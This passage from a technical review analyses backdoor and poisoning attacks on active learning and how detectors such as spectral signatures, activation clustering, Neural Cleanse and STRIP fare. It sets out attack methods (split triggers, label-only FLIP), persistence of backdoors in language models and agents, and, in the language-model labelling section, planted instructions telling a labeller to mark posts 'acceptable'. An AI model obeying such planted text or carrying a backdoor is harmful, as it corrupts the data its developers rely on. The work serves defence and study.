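| GTSRB | WaNet | 87% | 83–87% | 48% |
| CIFAR-10 | LIRA | 88% | 82% | 88% |
| CIFAR-10 | WaNet | 89% | 83–84% | 51% |

Splitting the trigger lowered the attack's success rate by no more than about seven percentage points, and on GTSRB the split LIRA trigger did better than the full one. The growing trigger worked well with LIRA but badly with WaNet. Mendez suggests that WaNet's early distortions were too weak for the model to learn. The growing WaNet trigger also used a different grid setting from the full one (*k* of 8 instead of 4), but split triggers with the same setting reached 77 to 89 per cent on CIFAR-10, so the grid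 alone doesn't explain the poor result.

These comparisons are rough. For the small network and ResNet-18, the thesis reports the same attack success figures for batches of 1,000 and 1,500, so it is unclear which batch size produced the split and growing results. The ranking also changed with the model. On GTSRB with ResNet-18 and 1 per cent poison, the 75 per cent success rate probably belongs to the growing WaNet trigger, compared with 22 to 35 per cent for the split triggers.

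Some of LIRA's success may not come from poisoning. On GTSRB with Inception-v3, split LIRA triggers ended with success rates between 71 and 73 per cent in every setting, and using five times as much poison changed the result by less than one point. LIRA's noise is designed to push a model towards the target class, so it may work even on a model with no backdoor. Testing an unpoisoned model on images with the same noise would show how much the poison contributed.

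It is also unclear how strong the growing triggers were at test time. Mendez says that the test images carried the "summed-up intensity of all previous cycles". Taken literally, that sum over 15 cycles is eight times the maximum strength used in training. The caption to her WaNet illustration describes a weaker trigger, with the largest distortion at each point in the image.

Mendez argues that split and growing triggers may be harder to detect because each cycle introduces only a small change. That is plausible but untested, since she did not run a detector on these triggers or on the full ones. The poisoned images in this experiment also had false labels, which an inspector could notice even if the trigger was faint.

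### Continuing the training or starting again

How poison builds up depends on how the developer retrains. Some developers continue from the previous cycle's parameters and train on either the newest batch or all labels collected so far. Others discard the parameters and train a new model on all the labels. The table assumes five poisoned images per batch, fifteen cycles and five passes over the data in each cycle.

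| Method of retraining | Times the model processes a poisoned image | If the attacker stops early | If the developer deletes all the poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue, newest batch only | 375 | Later training is clean, so the backdoor may fade | The backdoor may remain in the parameters |
| Continue, all labels | 3,000 | Training repeats the old poison every cycle | The backdoor may remain in the parameters |
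| Start again, all labels | 375 for the final model | Each new model can learn the backdoor from the old poison | The next model has no backdoor, unless its starting parameters contain one |

If training continues on all the labels collected so far, the earliest poisoned images get the most weight. By the end, the model has processed each of the first five poisoned images 75 times and each of the last five five times. If training continues on the newest batch alone, a split trigger is less likely to work, because the model may forget one piece while it learns the next.

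It is less clear which method makes a backdoor easier to plant. Mendez says that planting one in a partly trained model is known to be harder than planting it from the start of training. If so, starting again would help the attacker, because the new model would train on the accumulated poison before it had learned the ordinary features of each class. But Zhi and colleagues continued from the previous parameters in every cycle and still planted backdoors in models that already performed well. No published experiment seems to compare the methods on the same poisoned labels.

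ALA does not transfer between models, so retraining the model from new random parameters would probably hinder an attacker who tunes images to the current one. Images still in the pool would not be tuned to the new model, but those already in the labelled set would stay there.

The choice between training a new model and continuing from the old parameters matters most once the developer has found poisoned images. Suppose the labelled set contains 75 poisoned images and the developer finds and deletes 60. A new model would be trained on only the remaining 15 poisoned images, which may be too few to plant a backdoor. If the developer continued from the old parameters, the model would already have learned from all 75, and the remaining 15 might be enough to maintain the backdoor.

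### How well backdoors survive clean training

Even if the developer finds every poisoned image, continuing from the old parameters means fine-tuning a backdoored model on clean data. Most recent research on this problem concerns language models. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker who plants a backdoor before releasing a model and cannot influence what users do with it afterwards.

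The outcome depends on how clean training affects the backdoor. Let *L*_c be the loss on clean examples and *L*_b the loss on triggered examples with the attacker's chosen answer. A small step of clean training with learning rate *η* changes the backdoor loss by approximately

−*η* ∇*L*_b · ∇*L*_c.

If the gradients of the clean loss and the backdoor loss point in similar directions, clean training lowers the backdoor loss and reinforces the backdoor. If they point in opposite directions, clean training weakens the backdoor. If they are at right angles, a small training step has almost no effect on the backdoor.

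Cui and colleagues therefore searched for trigger words that aligned the two gradients. With an ordinary trigger, the gradients had a cosine similarity of 0.20, and fine-tuning on clean examples of the same sentiment-classification task cut attack success from 100 to 70 per cent. With the optimised trigger, the similarity was 0.60 and attack success stayed at 100 per cent. The similarity is only an approximate guide to what each training step does, because the researchers measured the gradients only at the model's last layer.

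Further training can weaken an ordinary backdoor. Cui and colleagues report that existing attacks lost 50 to 70 per cent of their effectiveness after several rounds of fine-tuning. They also found that techniques for preventing a model from forgetting earlier tasks helped backdoors persist. One such technique, data replay, mixes old training examples with new ones. An active learner that retrains on all its labelled data does much the same, so it also replays any undetected poisoned examples.

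*Malice in Agentland* (2025) reports that backdoors persist more strongly in language models that act as agents, carrying out tasks with software tools. After fine-tuning on up to 5,000 clean examples, attack success remained above 90 per cent on τ-Bench, a set of customer-service tasks, and at 100 per cent on WebArena, a set of web-browsing tasks. The initial training data was 50 per cent poisoned for τ-Bench and 25 per cent poisoned for WebArena. On τ-Bench, only 70 of the clean examples came from the benchmark's airline tasks, and that number stayed the same when the total rose from 1,000 to 5,000. These conditions differ from those of an active learner with 1 per cent poison that collects new labels for the same task.

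Some backdoors may survive because clean training hardly changes the parameters that store them. *ATAAT* (2026) describes such an attack on models that control robots from images and written instructions. The attack places the backdoor in parameters that were largely inactive, and clean fine-tuning mainly updates the active ones. It requires considerable control over training, so it suits a malicious supplier of pretrained models better than someone who slips images into a pool.

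Correcting the poisoned examples may work better than adding clean ones. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) reports an experiment with MNIST digits in which giving the triggered images their true labels and training further on them removed the backdoor. Training converged after 14 passes. The corrected labels teach the model directly that the trigger does not indicate the target class. A clean-label attack leaves no false labels to correct, so the developer would have to put the trigger on images of other classes and train the model to label them correctly. This is possible only if the developer has identified the trigger.

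Restarting from random parameters avoids these difficulties. But developers with few labels often restart from the same public pretrained network each time. If that network contains a backdoor, every restart restores it at full strength, whereas continuing from the previous cycle gives training on clean labels more time to weaken it.

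## What can annotators catch, and what can a labelling supplier corrupt?

The model learns from the labels that annotators return, however the developer retrains it. If an outsider puts stop signs with a white square into the pool, careful annotators label them "stop", which teaches the model to ignore the square. Annotators therefore block dirty-label poisoning that happens before the query, even if they never notice the attack. They don't block clean-label poisoning, because they judge what an image shows, and the correct label for a speed-limit sign with the square is also the one the attacker wants.

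### What annotators notice

Correct labels still make the attacker's work harder. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019) reports that the standard backdoor attack is ineffective with correctly labelled images, because the model can learn to classify them largely without the trigger. The attacker can overcome this by making the poisoned images harder to classify, but an annotator may notice heavy distortion.

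Claims about what annotators would notice often rest on the researchers' own judgement. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018) describes an attack that blends a transparent aeroplane into pictures of frogs. According to the paper, a labeller would almost certainly still choose "frog" at 30 per cent opacity, but the overlay is noticeable at 50 per cent. Zhi and colleagues say that human annotators cannot detect ALA's poison, but they tested it with the true labels instead of human annotators. The crowd workers in the Double-Cross test labelled noisy images correctly, but nobody asked them to report odd patterns.

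Annotators are also badly placed to spot a repeated pattern. A faint mark on one photograph could be a camera fault, and becomes suspicious only when it appears on many photographs of the same class. A platform that divides a batch among many workers may show each worker only one or two of the marked photographs. The developer has the whole batch and could view all the photographs of one class together.

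Mendez suggests teaching annotators to recognise triggers, but acknowledges that many modern triggers are imperceptible. Training annotators would not help against an intruder who alters the files after annotation.

### Planting a backdoor by changing only labels

*Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) describes how a dishonest labelling supplier can plant a backdoor without altering the training images. The trigger is a feature that some of the images already share, and the supplier gives all of those images the target label. Anyone can then activate the backdoor with a picture that naturally has the feature, or with one slightly edited to include it.

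FLIP, an attack on image classifiers, works even if the trigger never appears in the training images. Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023), in *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, describe three steps:

1. Train "expert" models on an ordinary poisoned dataset, with triggers and false labels, and save their parameters along the way.
2. Search for labels that make training on the clean images change a model's parameters in the same way.
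3. Rank the images by how strongly the search favours a wrong class over the right one, and change the labels of those at the top.

For the second step, let *θ* be an expert's parameters at some point in training. One training step on a poisoned batch changes them to *θ*′, while one step on the clean versions of the same images, with the attacker's labels, changes them to *φ*. The attacker adjusts the labels to minimise

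‖*θ*′ − *φ*‖² / ‖*θ*′ − *θ*‖².

If this were zero at every step, the false labels would reproduce the backdoored expert exactly.

On CIFAR-10, changing 1,000 of the 50,000 labels gave an attack success rate of 99.4 per cent and reduced clean accuracy by 1.8 percentage points. The success rate covers only triggered images from one source class, such as trucks that the attacker wants the model to classify as deer.

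*Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) partly reproduced FLIP. With 1,500 changed labels and a wave pattern as the trigger, the attack's success rate was 99.7 per cent, almost the same as the published figure. With a small patch, it was 32 per cent, against a published 99.9 per cent. Dey and Islam's patch changed only nine pixels, whereas Jha and colleagues describe a 3×3 patch in every corner, which may explain much of the gap.

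No published study has tested FLIP in active learning, where the attacker would face an extra difficulty. In these experiments, the attacker chose the most useful labels to change from a complete dataset. A supplier in active learning receives one queried batch at a time and has to return its labels before seeing the next. If the supplier changed 1,000 labels over 15 batches of 1,500, it would also have falsified 4.4 per cent of the labels it supplied.

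### Checking the supplier's labels

A person who looks at a truck labelled "deer" can see the mistake, but finding a wrong label doesn't prove an attack. Suppose honest annotators mislabel 5 per cent of images and a supplier falsifies another 2 per cent. A developer who has 100 random images relabelled can expect about seven errors instead of five, a difference that could easily be chance. The developer would need around 1,000 relabelled images to tell the two error rates apart reliably.

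The kind of labelling error can be stronger evidence of an attack than the number of errors. Honest annotators rarely mistake a truck for a deer, so a few dozen such errors would be suspicious. But they sometimes mistake a dog for a cat, so a supplier who wants to avoid notice would attack a pair of similar classes.

Dey and Islam tested an automatic check on such labels. For each image, it finds the most similar images in the dataset and counts how many have a different label. They scored the check by the chance that it rates a randomly chosen false label as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For dogs relabelled as cats, the check scored 0.546 when it measured similarity with the model trained on the false labels, and 0.967 when it used DINOv2, a public image model not trained on those labels.

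In a related check that also used DINOv2, the researchers removed the truck-to-deer backdoor by deleting 6 per cent of the data and retraining. For three pairs of more similar classes, about a quarter of the attack survived. Active learning might make such checks less reliable, because the learner queries images that resemble more than one class, and honest labels for those images will often differ from their neighbours' labels.

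### How much does a majority vote help?

Developers often ask three people to label each image and take the majority answer. Let *p* be the chance that a randomly assigned labeller is corrupt. Exactly two of the three are corrupt with probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*), and all three are with probability *p*³. The chance of a corrupt majority is therefore

3*p*² − 2*p*³.

When three randomly chosen labellers vote on each item, the chance of a corrupt majority is 2.8 per cent if 10 per cent of labellers are corrupt, and 10.4 per cent if 20 per cent are. At 50 per cent, voting is no safer than using a single labeller, and above that it helps the attacker.

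The formula assumes that the developer assigns labellers independently from a large workforce, that corrupt labellers all give the same false answer and that honest ones never make mistakes. In practice, an honest labeller's mistake can complete a corrupt majority. Suppose 10 per cent of labellers are corrupt and the others choose a wrong class 5 per cent of the time. With two classes, every mistake on an image the attacker wants mislabelled is a vote for the attacker's class, and the chance of a false majority doubles to 5.7 per cent. With ten classes and mistakes spread evenly among them, it rises only to 3.1 per cent. The real figure may be higher in active learning, which tends to select ambiguous images, because people are likely to make the same mistakes on them.

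A few corrupt workers would struggle to plant a backdoor even without a majority vote on each label. Suppose an accomplice gets 50 images of stop signs with a white square into the queried batch, and a tenth of the workers are corrupt. With one label per image, about 5 images are labelled "speed limit" and 45 "stop". The square then appears with the correct label nine times as often as with the false one, so the model is unlikely to learn the link. A majority vote would leave only one or two false labels.

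FLIP avoids this problem because the square never appears in training, but it needs false labels on particular images. If a tenth of the workers are corrupt and images are assigned at random, those workers would receive only about 100 of the 1,000 images FLIP needs mislabelled, and a majority vote would let only about 28 false labels through.

A corrupt labelling company is far more dangerous than a corrupt worker. If one company handles the whole order, it controls all three votes on each image and can falsify any label. To make the votes independent, the developer would have to send the same images to separate companies.

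### When one annotator labels much of the data

Active learning increases each annotator's share of the training set. A worker who labels 500 images contributes 1 per cent of a set of 50,000. In Mendez's runs with the smallest batches, the MNIST and CIFAR-10 sets had only 1,700 labels after the first query, so the same worker could have supplied 29 per cent of them.

Each label may also matter more, because uncertainty sampling picks images near the decision boundary, where a false label can move the boundary and change which images the learner queries next. *Corruption Robust Active Learning* studies this risk mathematically for a learner that sees a stream of examples from two classes. The learners it analyses discard candidate classifiers that make too many errors on the labels so far, and request new labels only where the remaining candidates disagree. If false labels make the learner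 discard the best candidate, it may stop requesting the labels that would reveal the mistake. The paper proves that a slightly more tolerant threshold for discarding candidates is enough when the corruption is benign, but can fail against corruption in general. It also proposes an algorithm that handles the general case.

Labels near the decision boundary may be less useful to an attacker who wants to create a backdoor. Mendez's dirty-label attacks usually worked worst on the images the model had classified least confidently. A dishonest annotator may therefore find it easier to damage the model's accuracy than to plant a trigger.

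Lin, Luley and Xiong (2021), in *Active Learning Under Malicious Mislabeling and Poisoning Attacks*, simulated the damage a malicious labeller can do. They used eleven labellers and 3,000 training images of aeroplanes and frogs from CIFAR-10. Ten labellers made honest mistakes 5 per cent of the time, and the eleventh deliberately labelled aeroplanes as frogs. When training images were chosen at random, accuracy was about 50 per cent, no better than guessing between two classes.

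That effect is surprisingly large, because if the eleven labellers shared the work equally, the malicious one would mislabel only about 9 per cent of the aeroplanes. Even with honest mistakes, about 86 per cent would still be labelled correctly.

Lin and colleagues' own method reached 89 per cent accuracy, using a third of the data on average. It queried varied images and added artificially altered copies of labelled ones. After each cycle, it measured accuracy on a protected set of images that the attacker did not know. If accuracy fell by more than a set amount, three other labellers checked the new batch. The method discarded images on which they disagreed and treated a labeller as less reliable if all three contradicted them. Because the method combined these changes, the overall comparison doesn't show how much the check on labellers contributed.

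The method uses three labellers because of an estimate that people classify CIFAR-10 images correctly 93.91 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, at least one of three labellers is right 99.98 per cent of the time. But the method keeps an image only if all three agree, and all three would be right only 83 per cent of the time. It would therefore discard about one good image in six, and a corrupt labeller could make it discard more by disagreeing.

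Mendez cites this work as a defence against backdoors in active learning, but the mislabelling attack in it has no trigger. The check on labellers starts only when accuracy falls, so a backdoor that barely affects clean accuracy would not start the check.

### Adding triggers without changing labels

An intruder who can edit files after annotation may prefer to leave the labels alone, so that a later check finds no errors in them. In her third experiment, Mendez added LIRA's noise or WaNet's warp to queried images of the target class and left their labels correct. She aimed to poison 2 or 5 per cent of a 1,500-image batch in each of 15 cycles. She then tested the triggers on images from other classes.

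The table compares the results for the small network with those for false labels from her fourth experiment. All use full-strength triggers and a target poisoning rate of 5 per cent. LIRA had the same strength in both experiments, but WaNet's grid differed, so its figures are less comparable.

| Dataset | LIRA, false labels | LIRA, correct labels | WaNet, false labels | WaNet, correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
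| MNIST | 100% | 79% | 100% | 95% |
| GTSRB | 87% | 22% | 97% | 44% |
| CIFAR-10 | 97% | 91% | 98% | 92% |

Keeping the labels correct weakens the attack only slightly on CIFAR-10 but greatly on the traffic signs of GTSRB. One reason is that the attacker can then use only the target-class images that the learner queries. A batch of *Q* images from *C* equally common classes contains about *Q*/*C* of them. With a batch of 1,500 images and GTSRB's 43 classes, that is about 35, fewer than half of the 75 needed for a 5 per cent poisoning rate. With CIFAR-10's ten classes, it is about 150, twice the number needed.

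The highest possible poisoning rate is therefore 1/*C* on average, or 2.3 per cent for GTSRB. Raising the target from 2 to 5 per cent requires 45 more poisoned images per batch, but only about five more are available in the average GTSRB batch. GTSRB's classes vary in size, so an attacker can poison more images by targeting a common sign. Mendez suggests that spreading the learner's queries more evenly over the classes would ease the shortage. This would help with a class that the learner rarely queries, but an even spread would still give only 35 images of each sign per batch.

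An intruder who used all 35 images of that class would also leave the batch with no clean ones, so anyone who looked at the class separately would see the trigger on every image, if it was visible.

The shortage doesn't explain all the results. MNIST also has ten classes, yet with ResNet-18, LIRA succeeded only 14 per cent of the time and WaNet 61 per cent. The learner queried fewer target-class images as that run went on, but this doesn't obviously explain why WaNet did so much better. Mendez suggests that noise designed to change a prediction is less effective when the label stays the same. Since LIRA's noise pushes the model towards the target class, it may make images of that class easier to classify and leave the model with less to learn from the trigger.

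The Inception-v3 results are harder to interpret. On CIFAR-10, both triggers succeeded 100 per cent of the time with correct labels, whereas WaNet had reached only about 76 per cent with false labels. On MNIST, adding more poison reduced LIRA's success rate from 100 to 75 per cent. As in the other Inception-v3 runs, some of this success may not have come from poisoning.

### Poisoning before or after the query

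Mendez's fourth experiment compared poisoning the pool with poisoning the queried batches, using the small network and randomly chosen images. If the learner is equally likely to query poisoned and clean images, both methods put the same number of poisoned images into training at a given poisoning rate, whatever the size of the pool. At 1 per cent on MNIST, either method would add about 225 poisoned images, at about 15 per cycle.

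The success rates were nevertheless different.

| Dataset | Trigger | Pool, 1% | Batches, 1% | Pool, 5% | Batches, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | LIRA | 87% | 100% | 62% | 100% |
| MNIST | WaNet | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GTSRB | LIRA | 54% | 75% | 86% | 87% |
| GTSRB | WaNet | 63% | 87% | 90% | 97% |
| CIFAR-10 | LIRA | 81% | 88% | 79% | 97% |
| CIFAR-10 | WaNet | 51% | 89% | 75% | 98% |

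Mendez's explanation is that the learner did not query some of the poisoned images in the pool. This is plausible for LIRA, whose noise could make the model more confident. It might also explain why LIRA did worse on MNIST with five times as much poison, if the model learned the trigger early and then stopped querying images that carried it.

The clean-accuracy results fit this explanation less well. False labels can reduce accuracy, so a learner that skipped many of the poisoned images should have lost less. But poisoning the pool reduced clean accuracy more than poisoning the batches did in all 12 comparisons. On GTSRB, even the batch attacks reduced it more than similar attacks on the same network in the first experiment, where the loss was less than 5 percentage points. Something else may have differed between the runs, such as the clean model used for comparison. Forcing a random 225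 of the poisoned pool images into training would show how much of the gap comes from the learner's choices.

The experiment also seems to ignore the protection annotators provide by correcting false labels. Mendez's software normally assigned the true labels, but a model would not learn to link a trigger to a target class from correctly labelled images of random classes. WaNet could hardly have reached 99 per cent on MNIST unless the poisoned images kept false labels after the query. Real annotators would have corrected most of those labels, so the pool results probably overstate what an outsider could achieve with randomly chosen images.

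### When a language model does the labelling

Some developers use a language model instead of people to label data. *Chasing Shadows* (2025), a review of pitfalls in security research on language models, warns that such labels may look correct but be subtly flawed. As with automatic image labelling, an outsider could exploit the model's mistakes to get false labels on triggered examples.

A majority vote offers less protection when all three answers come from the same language model, because they are likely to share the same mistake. The formula for independent labellers therefore doesn't apply. Text in the pool could also contain instructions to the labelling model, such as a request to mark a post "acceptable". The model might obey an instruction that a human annotator would probably find suspicious.

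The labelling model may also have a backdoor. Jha and colleagues studied a similar arrangement with image classifiers, in which a "teacher" model labels clean images and a "student" model learns from the labels. An ordinary backdoor attack succeeded 99.8 per cent of the time on the teacher but only 0.2 per cent of the time on the student, because the training images had no triggers to activate the teacher's backdoor. A version of FLIP called softFLIP did pass a backdoor to the student, by altering the probabilities that the teacher gave to each class.

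If outsiders could add images to the pool, the student would lose its protection against the ordinary backdoor. An attacker could upload images containing the trigger, and a backdoored labelling model would give them the target label, which is ordinary dirty-label poisoning. The attacker would need both to tamper with the labelling model and to get images into the queried batch.

Using a second language model to check the data may not be enough either. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found that text written by one model could pass on a hidden preference to another model trained on it, even after a model that knew how the attack worked had filtered the text. They studied written answers rather than class labels. No published experiment seems to test a language model as the annotator in a backdoor attack on active learning.

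## Do backdoor detectors work on small, selected and changing data?

A poisoned image that annotators label without suspicion may still leave a trace in the model trained on it. In 2018 and 2019, researchers proposed four detection methods that later studies still use or test. Spectral signatures and activation clustering pick out suspicious training examples, Neural Cleanse inspects the trained model, and STRIP screens the inputs that people submit to it.

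| Detector | What the developer needs | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | The labelled set, a model trained on it and an upper limit on the amount of poison | Poisoned training examples |
| Activation clustering | The labelled set and a model trained on it | Poisoned training examples |
| Neural Cleanse | The model and some correctly labelled clean images | The target class and an approximate trigger |
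| STRIP | The model and some clean images | Inputs that carry the trigger |

None of these methods was originally tested in active learning, so their performance on a small, selected and growing labelled set must largely be inferred from how they work.

The first two methods examine one class at a time, and the poisoned share of the target class can be much higher than that of the whole set. By the end of Mendez's largest MNIST runs with 1 per cent poison, 225 of 23,700 labelled images carried a trigger. All 225 had the target label, so they made up about 9 per cent of that class. In the same runs on GTSRB, which has 43 classes, the share would be about 30 per cent for a class of average size. The share can be much lower early in a run. Five poisoned images among 1,700 labelled MNIST images are about 3 per cent of the target class.

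### Spectral signatures

A trigger helps the model predict the target label, so training tends to amplify it in the model's internal representation of an image, which is a list of numbers. Poisoned images may then stand apart from clean images with the same label. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, use this in five steps:

1. Train a model on all the labelled data.
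2. For each class, subtract the average representation from the representation of every example.
3. Find the direction *v* in which the results vary most.
4. Give each example *x* the score ((*R*(*x*) − *R̄*) · *v*)², where *R*(*x*) is its representation and *R̄* is the class average.
5. Delete the highest-scoring examples and train a new model from random parameters.

Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, adding 250 or 500 poisoned images to a class of 5,000. In the worst result, 57 of the 250 remained in the data, but the retrained model assigned only 2.0 per cent of triggered images to the target class, against 1.2 per cent for a model trained on clean data. A detector can therefore miss some poisoned images and still stop the attack, if too few remain to create a backdoor.

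The method has more difficulty when poison is scarce. Let *ε* be the poisoned share of a class, and let *σ*² be an upper limit on how much the clean or the poisoned representations vary in any direction. Tran and colleagues prove that the method separates the two groups if the distance *D* between their averages satisfies

*D*² ≥ 6*σ*²/*ε*.

The condition requires a distance of 7.7*σ* when 10 per cent of the class is poisoned, 14*σ* at 3 per cent and 24*σ* at 1 per cent. It is sufficient but not necessary, so the method may work at shorter distances.

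The finite-sample version of the proof also requires the size of the class, *n*, to grow at least in proportion to (*d* log *n*)/*ε*, where *d* is the number of values in the representation. The number of poisoned examples, *εn*, must therefore grow at least in proportion to *d* log *n*. Tran and colleagues don't specify the constant, but five or fifteen poisoned images are unlikely to be enough when the representation has several hundred values.

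Poisoning a small share of the training data can be enough for an attacker. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) reports that attacks on models that process program code reached a 100 per cent success rate in every configuration, even with 1 per cent of the data poisoned.

The method also removes labelled examples whether or not any are poisoned. Tran and colleagues remove 1.5 times the assumed maximum amount of poison from every class. A developer with 1,700 labelled examples who assumes that at most 5 per cent are poisoned would delete about 128, equivalent to about a quarter of the 500 that annotators had just labelled.

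Poisoned images with correct labels may not look unusual to a detector. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested spectral signatures on such an attack, with 100 poisoned images in a set of about 800. The researchers specified which class to examine and let the detector flag 135 images. It found none of the poisoned images for most pairs of classes, and almost half of them at best. Random flagging would have found about 15, so in most pairs the poisoned images must have looked more typical of their class than the clean ones.

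### Activation clustering

Activation clustering also compares representations within a class, but divides them into two groups instead of ranking them. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* describes the procedure. The developer takes each example's values from the model's last hidden layer, reduces them to ten numbers and runs a standard clustering algorithm set to find two clusters. The algorithm returns two clusters even if the class is clean, so the developer needs a further test to decide whether one of them is poison. The paper proposes three:

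- **Size.** Poison should form the smaller cluster. In the experiments, classes with 15 per cent poison usually split 85 to 15, whereas clean classes split more evenly, with 70 to 30 the most uneven result.
- **Separation.** The silhouette score measures how well two clusters fit the data. Clean classes scored 0.11 or less and most poisoned ones at least 0.15.
- **Reclassification.** The developer trains a new model without one cluster and uses it to classify the removed images. Honest images should mostly get their own label back, while mislabelled ones should mostly get the label of the class they came from.

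Clustering separated poisoned from clean examples almost perfectly in tests where poison made up at least 10 per cent of the target class. With 3 per cent poison in a class of 175 images, the poisoned cluster would contain only five images, and a few unusual clean images could form a cluster of the same size.

The silhouette score was least useful for the most varied class, a collection of different warning signs, which scored 0.09 both with and without poison. Reclassification still identified the poison in that class, because the new model assigned 99 per cent of the removed poisoned images to their source class.

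Other evidence suggests caution about the silhouette score. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) compared scores for sets of clean images with scores for sets that also contained triggered images. The scores overlapped, and many clean sets scored among the highest. The triggers were patterns that fooled models trained without poisoned data, so planted backdoors may be easier to separate.

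Faint triggers also make detection harder. According to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), clean and poisoned representations do not separate well when the trigger is a single pixel on CIFAR-10 images. Tran and colleagues included single-pixel triggers in their CIFAR-10 tests and still removed most of the poisoned examples, so ranking may work in some cases where clustering fails.

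### Reconstructing the trigger

A developer who has a suspect model but not its training data can try to work out the trigger. Wang, Yao and colleagues reason in *Neural Cleanse* that a backdoor creates a shortcut, so adding a small square to every image may be enough to make a backdoored model classify them all as speed-limit signs, while a clean model would require a large change to the images.

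Their method searches for the smallest such change for each class in turn. Let Δ be a pattern of colours and *m* a mask with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, where 1 replaces the pixel with the pattern and 0 leaves it alone. For a possible target class *y*, the search minimises

*L*(*f*((1 − *m*) · *x* + *m* · Δ), *y*) + *λ*|*m*|

over a set of clean images *x*, where *f* is the model and *L* its loss. The first term makes the model choose *y*, and the second keeps the changed area small.

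The developer then compares the sizes of the reconstructed triggers. For each class, the anomaly index is the distance between its trigger size and the median size, divided by 1.4826 times the median of all such distances. Wang and colleagues treat a class as infected if its trigger is unusually small and its index exceeds 2. Each of the six backdoored models they tested had an index above 3, and the matching clean models stayed below 2. The method also wrongly flagged some uninfected classes in the backdoored models, including 23 of the 1,283 classes in a face classifier.

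The comparison needs several classes. With only two, the median lies halfway between the two trigger sizes, so both are equally far from it and always have an index of 1/1.4826, or 0.67. The test can therefore never flag a backdoor. In this form, it is unsuitable for a content filter that sorts adverts into "acceptable" and "unacceptable", the kind of system that Double-Cross threatens.

A small labelled set hinders Neural Cleanse less than the first two methods, because its search uses clean images and does not have to find the poisoned ones. The quality of the model matters more. If a model is trained only on a seed set, small changes to the images might shift its predictions towards several classes even without a backdoor, and a real trigger would then not stand out.

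A weak backdoor may also escape detection. Wang and colleagues adjusted the search so that the reconstructed trigger redirected more than 99 per cent of clean images. ALA's backdoor on CIFAR-10 worked about 44 per cent of the time, so the search would probably need a larger or stronger pattern to reach that threshold, and this pattern could look much like the patterns for clean classes. Wang and colleagues found that the exact threshold made little difference, but all their backdoors worked more than 95 per cent of the time.

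The method can still be practical when the model is retrained repeatedly. The search took about 15 seconds per class on the face classifier, so a developer with ten classes and a similar model could repeat it after every cycle in a few minutes.

### Blending images

STRIP tests an image by laying other images over it. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a digit classifier whose backdoor targets the number 7. When an ordinary 8 was blended with other digits, the predictions varied. When the 8 had the trigger on it, the model predicted 7 every time, because the trigger outweighed everything else in the picture.

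To score an image, STRIP blends it with *N* random clean images and averages the entropy of the model's *N* predictions. A low average suggests a trigger. The developer sets the threshold using only clean images, for instance so that it wrongly rejects 1 per cent of them. At that threshold, STRIP missed none of the 2,000 triggered images in each of its CIFAR-10 and GTSRB tests, and 1.85 per cent of the MNIST images with a square trigger.

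STRIP still separated clean and triggered images perfectly when Gao and colleagues laid a semi-transparent cartoon over the entire picture. They note that large triggers reportedly evade Neural Cleanse, whose search favours small patterns. ALA's wave and Double-Cross's noise both cover the whole image, so STRIP may work better against them than Neural Cleanse. However, the cartoon trigger worked 99.98 per cent of the time, and a half-learned trigger would not dominate a blended image in the same way. Gao and colleagues also acknowledge that STRIP appears ineffective against a trigger that works only on certain classes, unless the developer already has some triggered examples.

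STRIP is of little use on a newly queried batch. Uncertainty sampling selects images on which the model's predictions are uncertain, whereas a trigger the model had already learned would make its predictions confident. The developer would have to screen the labelled set after retraining, or screen users' inputs after deployment.

The threshold also has to change with the model. In one CIFAR-10 test, clean images had an average entropy of 0.97 and a standard deviation of 0.30, which put the threshold for rejecting 1 per cent of them at 0.28. As a model trains on more labels and becomes more confident, the entropy of clean images is likely to fall, and an old threshold would reject more of them. To recalculate the threshold, the developer needs a set of trusted clean images. With only 100 of them, the lowest 1 per cent is a single image, so the threshold depends heavily on Gao and colleagues'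 assumption that the entropies follow a normal distribution.

### Unusual examples

Active learning conflicts with anomaly detection because it selects examples unlike those the model already handles well, and many detectors treat unusual examples as suspect. A developer who deletes the most unusual images in each class may lose the labels that active learning was meant to collect.

The labelled set also mixes random and selected images by design. After Mendez's smallest first query, an MNIST class would contain about 120 randomly chosen images from the seed set and 50 that the learner selected as difficult. If these form separate clusters, the class will split roughly 70 to 30 even without poison. This matches the most uneven split that activation clustering produced for clean classes. A developer who treats a cluster of 30 per cent as suspicious would therefore raise a false alarm.

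Reclassification may not solve the problem. Suppose the smaller cluster contains correctly labelled photographs of cats that look like dogs. A model trained without them may well classify most of them as dogs, just as it would dogs that an attacker had labelled "cat". Someone would have to look at the pictures to tell the two cases apart.

But variety within a class does not necessarily hide the poison. Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into one "pets" class and added cars with the trigger. Their method removed all of the poisoned cars. Activation clustering was similarly successful on a class that combined three digits. In both cases the poisoned images came from a different class and had false labels, which made them easier to separate. In dirty-label attacks, varied data is therefore more likely to make the developer discard clean examples than miss poisoned ones. Clean-label attacks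 are harder to detect because the poisoned images do belong to the class.

Ying and Wu (2023), in *DLP*, show that the two aims can conflict directly. They used entropy, a measure from active learning, to clean a dataset in which 10 per cent of the images carried a trigger. Their model learned the triggers faster than the ordinary features, so after brief training they treated the lowest-entropy images as poisoned and the highest-entropy ones as clean.

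If a developer applied that rule to the pool before the first query, ALA's images would count as some of the safest, because the attacker tuned them for high entropy. The rule might still work on the labelled set after retraining, since the retrained model seemed more confident about ALA's leftover images.

### What a small set makes possible

A developer with few labelled images can look at all of them. At five seconds an image, one person could go through 8,700 images in about 12 hours. The 1.28 million photographs in ImageNet would take nearly 1,800 hours.

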